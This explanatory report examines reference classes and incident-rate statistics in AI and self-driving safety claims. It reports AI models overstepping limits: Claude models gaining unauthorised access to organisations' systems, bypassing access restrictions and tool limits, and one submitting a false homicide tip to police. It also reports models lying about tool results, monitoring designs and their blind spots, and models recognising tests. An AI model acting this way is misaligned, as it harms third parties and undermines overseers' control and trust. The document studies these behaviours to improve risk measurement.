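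Anthropic's August 2026 report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects behaviour across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only with particular ones. The distinction matters for reference classes because a long record of ordinary use is strong evidence against pervasive misalignment but can miss the context-dependent kind. If a model misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain about 1,000 examples. If it misbehaved only in a situation that arises once in 10 million conversations, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none.

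Anthropic's claims partly reflect this difference. It calls undetected severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", citing experience with earlier models among other evidence. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low. But it lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine any inference from smaller models to larger ones.

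*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. With only that access, an outside reviewer can test the report's reasoning but can't count the transcripts behind it again.

### Errors that average out and single errors that matter

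A low average failure rate is enough for only some uses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its developers train it through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The argument is meant to show that the agent is mostly honest, so it must also claim that the setting can tolerate some errors. The average rate is the right thing to measure if a few false results among thousands only slow the research down, but not if one false result could lead the company to release a dangerous system.

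Most of the assistant's ordinary failures, such as slightly wrong answers about colds, do limited harm even if there are a thousand of them, and the maker can correct the cause when it notices a pattern. In emergencies, one wrong answer can kill someone, so the hospital also needs to know the chance of any failure over the whole period of use. If the assistant fails in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the chance of at least one failure in 200 emergencies is 18%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000, and demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 trials without a failure.

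Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in its August report. For most reversible threats, it argues that a misaligned model would probably have to act many times to cause a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. In March, METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to closer to 100%. If monitors see a random 10% of actions and recognise every bad one they see, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one of 10 attempts and a 99.5% chance with 50, but only a 10% chance if there is just one attempt. The calculation fails if the model misbehaves only where nobody is monitoring it.

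### Whether to state a number

Some reviewers want developers to publish failure rates and compare them with limits set in advance. In MIRI's essay, a former refinery engineer estimates that well-run plants accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source. Mature industries also tell decision-makers the residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. The engineer knew of no major AI lab that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

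In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers map each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate its likelihood and severity, and that regulators compare the results with limits on tolerable risk. They don't regard safety cases as a substitute for this modeling, because safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. Capability test scores aren't estimates of harm either. A high score in chemistry is one input to such an estimate, which also depends on who might misuse the model and how.

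The main objection to such figures is that they can look much more precise than the evidence allows. For the same 200 clean emergencies, the bounds in the sensitivity table run from 0.001% to 1.5%, a factor of 1,500. Even an official limit can be far from the observed failure rate. The MIRI essay gives NASA's limit as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1 in 100. AI developers lack the decades of failure records and detailed process models that refineries have.

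Advocates of numbers can reply that verbal ratings obscure even more than numbers do. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell whether that means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. A hospital that lets the assistant answer 200 emergencies a year has also accepted some failure rate, even if nobody has written it down.

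The sceptics' best reply is that a numerical limit encourages makers to choose whichever assumption meets it. A maker that must show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 could choose K = 9. This is harder to do with a claim about mechanism. If the maker claims that any message mentioning chest pain triggers a fixed instruction to call an ambulance, a reviewer can check by reading the code and trying some messages.

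Limits can also be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Estimated probabilities are compatible with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine the two. They concede that fixed guarantees are difficult for AI because its internal workings are opaque.

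For the assistant, the best compromise is probably to give a rough figure and state the assumptions behind it. Engineers often round probabilities to the nearest power of ten, as the MIRI essay describes. Except at K = 9, the clean-record bounds in the table lie between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 67, and 200 conversations can't support much more precision than that. A developer who can't estimate even a rough probability can still make predictions that could turn out false. METR wanted Anthropic to make more such predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

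### Limiting use to the conditions tested

The maker could avoid much of this argument by not letting the assistant handle emergencies. A separate program, or guard, would look for warning signs in each message and send users whose messages contain them to a nurse or an ambulance service. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs like this because engineers can thoroughly check the simpler components that protect users from an AI system nobody fully understands, so the whole system can be dependable even if the AI isn't.

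The safety case still needs some numbers, but they are easier to obtain. If the nurse or ambulance service handles every redirected user correctly, the system fails only when the guard misses an emergency and the assistant then gives bad advice:

failure rate = (share of emergencies missed) × (failure rate in those missed)

If a guard misses 1 in 100 emergencies and the assistant fails in 1 in 10 of those, the two together fail in 1 in 1,000. Bounding each rate at 95% confidence takes 299 trials of the guard and 29 of the assistant, all without a failure, and both bounds then hold together with at least 90% confidence. The 29 have to be emergencies that the guard missed, because those are likely to be vaguer and harder than the rest. Finding them could take about 2,900 emergencies, nearly as many as testing the assistant directly, but clinicians would have far less to grade. A computer can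 run thousands of past patients' descriptions through the guard, and clinicians need to judge only the assistant's 29 answers.

A guard also has drawbacks. If it redirects 2% of ordinary conversations, it will send about 20,000 people per million conversations to a nurse unnecessarily, compared with about 100 real emergencies. Some users may also learn to leave out the words that trigger it, so the assistant would again handle emergencies, but without the label.

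The maker therefore needs monitoring that detects use outside the permitted class. It can have clinicians label a random sample of the conversations that the guard let through, and withdraw the claim if emergencies make up a larger share of them than the safety case assumed. The sample must be large, because missed emergencies should be very rare. The maker can also send any conversation that fits none of the listed operating conditions to a person.

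Monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were meant to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

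Safety cases can also overstate how thoroughly the monitoring has been tested. Anthropic (2026) amended its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

Sometimes a safety case leaves out a whole area of use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February risk report. It later judged that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it changed its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown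 to us". This is sensible, because finding one overlooked area of use is evidence that the original search was not thorough enough.

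## Published incident rates and their denominators

An incident-rate claim is a published statement of how often a system fails or causes harm per unit of use, such as "0.1% of conversations". Few people outside a company read its safety cases, but many see these figures. Whoever calculates the rate chooses which failures to count, what to divide them by, how to look for them and which months to include. Those choices determine the reference class, whether or not the publisher mentions them.

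### Four decisions behind a rate

Suppose the million conversations with the medical assistant contain 8 million replies and come from 200,000 people, and that each of the 1,000 failures was a single bad reply to a different person.

| Denominator | Exposure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 8,000,000 | 0.0125% |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| People | 200,000 | 0.5% |

The events are the same in every row, but the highest rate is 40 times the lowest. Someone about to ask a question probably cares most about the rate per conversation, while a health service planning for complaints needs the rate per person. The denominator for AI agents is often a task, which could take two minutes or a whole day, and for cars it is usually a mile.

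The maker can choose the numerator just as freely. It could count every wrong answer, only those a patient acted on, or only those that put someone in hospital. Each successive choice gives a lower rate.

A published rate leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Suppose the maker found its 1,000 failures through complaints and automatic flags, and clinicians then find 5 more in a random sample of 5,000 of the other conversations. That 0.1% implies about 1,000 missed failures in the whole record, so the true rate is roughly double the published one. False alarms inflate the rate, and they matter most when real failures are rare. If a clinician wrongly marks 1% of good answers as bad, a perfect assistant will appear to fail in about 2 of 200 emergencies, the same result that earlier looked like decent evidence of a problem.

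The time window determines which versions of the system and which seasons the rate covers. It also changes any rate per person, because someone who uses the assistant for a year has more chances to get a bad answer than someone who uses it for a week.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published an unusually thorough attempt to forecast incident rates before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which works as follows:

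1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Have another AI model grade the replies for every kind on the list, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

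The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 were disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers revised their forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, after its release but froze them before looking at the results.

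These are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the actual rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before.

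The 92% figure has its own reference class problem because the class is defined by the outcome, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the usual test 16 times (59%). The sample behind the 92% is also small, and 12 right out of 13 is compatible with a long-run accuracy of 64%.

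A forecast that takes much less work, because it assumes that each rate will stay the same, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer could combine the two forecasts with a credibility weight, as an insurer would, but would need records from more releases to set the weight well.

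OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the error remained, so most of it came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

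The mix of conversations changed too little between releases to distort the estimates much, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use data from an earlier model's users. But these were ordinary users a few months apart. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Estimates from WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, so outside auditors without access to private records could learn something from it.

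In the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than they did between models, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A single week's rate could therefore mislead readers about the model even if every count is correct.

### Test recognition and missing users

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of staged cases looking like tests. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests. Most of the mislabelled real conversations involved people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

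These figures measure whether a model can spot a test when asked. The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned, without being asked, that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the runs in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

The sample covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, programming agents, use through other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. OpenAI had privacy or technical reasons for some of these exclusions, but the exclusions could matter a great deal for medical advice. A worried person may well choose a temporary chat, or attach a photograph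 of a rash or blood results. If a hospital built the model into its own software, that use would also be excluded.

### Behaviours too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least 10 times among roughly 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. To keep the chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds to at most 5%, each kind needs a 99.5% chance of appearing at least 10 times. This requires an expected count of about 20, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 0.00286% (about 1 in 35,000).

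This standard is demanding for common conditions but very loose for rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is an emergency, 700,000 conversations contain about 70. A new kind of failure would have to occur in 29% of emergencies to reach the threshold. If it occurred in 10% of them, the expected count would be 7, and the chance of seeing 10 or more would be only 17%.

A developer can measure somewhat lower rates for a behaviour it already knows about. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to work below about 1 in 200,000 messages. If we treat messages and conversations alike for simplicity, that limit corresponds to a failure rate of 5% in emergencies.

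Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The assistant would have this failure rate if it failed in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the limit its maker wanted to claim in its safety case. The rate per conversation sounds extremely low because it also counts conversations that are not emergencies.

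The researchers suggest oversampling failure-prone conversations and reweighting the results. The assistant's maker could go further and replay every emergency it has on record. From 30 million stored conversations, it would get about 3,000 emergencies. If the model failed in none of them and its replies were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.1%. The maker would still need a reliable way to find the emergencies. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as order medicine, old conversations may not contain the requests that lead to new failures.

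### How often people are in crisis and how often the model fails them

OpenAI has also published figures on a real high-stakes condition. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how much of ChatGPT's use involves signs of serious distress:

| Signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
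| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, mainly because one worrying message puts a user in the count, while that person's other messages lower the share of messages. The suicide row also mixes definitions. Its user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give yearly ones, because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

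OpenAI calls these initial estimates and explains that detection is difficult at such low rates. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 11 messages in every 10,000, and about one of those will actually show signs of psychosis.

All of these percentages measure how common the conversations are, not how often the model fails in them, so they belong to the operational profile. OpenAI reported that, in real traffic, an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. But a 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%, and a person in crisis would face a very different risk in each case.

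The absolute figures come from tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The updated model gave unsatisfactory responses in 8% of the mental-health cases, 9% of the self-harm cases and 3% of the emotional-reliance cases. OpenAI chose the cases because they were likely to draw bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If the tests are harder than real conversations, these rates are cautious estimates of the real ones, by the earlier argument about stress testing. The rates are also uncertain because the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

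It is tempting to fill the gap by dividing one published rate by another. The deployment study gives the rate of bad replies in similar categories for GPT-5.4, so a reader might try this:

| | Messages with signs, October 2025, per 100,000 | Bad replies, March 2026, per 100,000 | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 10 | 5.2 | 52% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 50 | 3.7 | 7% |
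| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 | 107% |

A failure rate can't be 107%, so the numerator and denominator must describe different classes. The October figures cover what users wrote across ChatGPT, while the March figures cover one model's replies in a filtered part of the traffic. A reply can encourage dependence even when the user has shown no sign of it. The 52% and 7% are no more reliable than the 107%, but the mistake is harder to notice because they are below 100%.

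### Tesla's crash rates and the cars it compares them with

Incident rates are often published as comparisons, which adds a second reference class. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about once every 57,000 miles. That rate is four times Tesla's own figure for the average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and more than eight times the figure Fortune attributes to the US road-safety regulator, one crash every 500,000 miles. The two comparisons differ mostly because the human-driver figures use different thresholds for how serious an event must be to be recorded.

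Tesla's privately owned cars have driven far more miles, and people have argued about them for longer. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures on the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and for cars using only active safety features such as emergency braking. It did not give separate counts of crashes and miles, or a clear definition of a crash. Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where all drivers crash less often per mile.

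The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted for road type using a study that had recorded where owners of the same models drove with and without Autopilot. Tesla's figures implied that cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often than cars with active safety features alone. After this adjustment, the difference was 10%. Goodall also used surveys of Tesla owners to adjust for driver age and found that this would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. The 10% is a rough estimate because the published figures were so sparse that he had to combine separate sources, but most of the apparent benefit still came from the choice of roads.

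Tesla's present claims concern a newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a human driver watches. A letter to the regulator from Senator Markey's office quotes a claim of "85% less crashes", based on a revised Tesla method. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the comparison group. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for driving without the system:

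| Comparison group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| All US drivers | 660,000 |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |

If "85% less" refers to the US average, Tesla's rate is about one major collision every 4.4 million miles. That is about 50% lower than the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard for its European applications, reports reductions of 40% to 69% against those manually driven Teslas, depending on road type. The rest of the 85% comes from differences between a modern Tesla, with its driver, and the average American car. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, makes a similar objection to an earlier version of the claims, noting that the average US car is more than 12 years old. He calls Tesla's report marketing, not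 a serious safety analysis.

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, and says the US average has weaknesses that could bias it in either direction. For example, the regulator estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries aren't reported to the police, which makes ordinary drivers look safer than they are. The government data also don't usefully separate motorways from other roads, so Tesla split the national average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. Its "US average" for each type of road therefore depends partly on Tesla's own data.

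Even the comparison within the fleet doesn't account for the driver's choices. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they may take over when the road looks difficult. The rate therefore measures how the car and an attentive driver perform together, on the miles where the driver chose to use the system.

A count of zero can be strong evidence when exposure is known. EVWire (2026) reports Tesla's figures for five European countries between April and July 2026. Cars using the supervised system had no motorway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres, and manually driven Teslas had 88 in 429.3 million. At the manual rate, we would expect 8.6 collisions in 41.9 million kilometres, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 5,000. The 95% upper bound on the supervised system's collision rate is roughly a third of the manual rate. This supports a real difference on those motorways,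 but the figures don't show how much of it is due to the software and how much to the conditions in which drivers chose to use it.

### Incidents without exposure

Tesla publishes miles driven, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases without giving rates. In these cases, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

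According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide, and the model used a police tip form to submit an invented report of having seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

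One case proves that this can happen and that the instructions had a gap. It also justified a response, and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But it can't show whether Haiku 4.5 does this more often than other models or whether the problem is growing. The rate per page would be 1 in 10,000 if the model had visited 10,000 pages, but 1 in 10 million if it had visited 10 million.

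Knowing the number of pages would only partly help, because most web pages don't have a form that can mislead a murder investigation. If 1 page in 1,000 had a comparable form, 10,000 pages would include 10 such forms, and the model would have misused one of them. The failure rate in the high-stakes condition would then be about 10%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%.

Anthropic's two searches for its cybersecurity incidents had very different denominators. Three incidents in the first search's 141,000 security-test transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, while four in the wider search's 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included a lot of material unlike the tests in which the incidents happened. The first rate is much more relevant to someone about to run another security test, although the first search missed a case.

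Late detection makes a count too low as well. The model sent the false tip on 18 July, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". A summary published at the end of August would have listed no false tips. If 10 incidents happen each month and each takes two months to find, a report on July to September, published on the last day of September, would include the 10 from July and miss the other 20. Insurers have the same problem with late claims, so they add an estimate for those "incurred but not reported".

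Anthropic limited its claim of minimal real-world impact to the cases it had identified "to date". The company kept live access off until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour, so the number of unknown cases was evidently still in doubt.

### A minimum statement

Anyone who publishes an incident rate could avoid most of these problems by including the following:

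- what counts as an incident, and who or what judges it
- the number of incidents and the amount of exposure, with the unit
- the version of the system and the dates
- which uses the data leave out
- how the publisher looked for incidents, how many it probably missed and how long detection takes
- the exposure and incidents in each high-stakes condition, with an interval, even if the count is zero
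- for a comparison, how the other group differs
- for borrowed evidence, where it comes from and how much weight it gets

Companies that consider exact exposure figures commercially sensitive could publish rounded ones. If a reader knows there were "about 100" emergencies, they can tell that the data can't support a rate of 1 in 10,000. A publisher can also give an estimated miss rate for its monitor without explaining how the monitor works, since those details could help people evade it.

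The assistant's maker might write:

"Between January and June, version 4 had 1,000,000 text conversations with adults. Through complaints and automatic flags, we found 1,000 failures (answers that a clinician judged wrong), or 0.1% of conversations. Clinicians also read 5,000 of the other conversations, chosen at random, and found 5 more failures, so the true rate is probably nearer 0.2%. About 100 conversations were emergencies, too few for the overall rate to show how often version 4 fails in them. Two clinicians graded those 100 and another 100 from a supervised trial of the same version, and found no failures. Based on these 200 alone, the failure rate in emergencies could be as high as 1.5%. We have no results for children, for messages with photographs or for later versions."

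If the clinicians had found 2 failures in the 200 emergencies they graded, the maker would report a failure rate of 1% for emergencies, with an interval from 0.12% to 3.6%. Since they found none, the maker might prefer to publish the smaller upper bound of 0.25%, which also uses data from ordinary use, with K = 998. It should then add that the calculation treats the ordinary record as equivalent to about 1,000 emergencies, and that clinicians have graded only 200 real ones.
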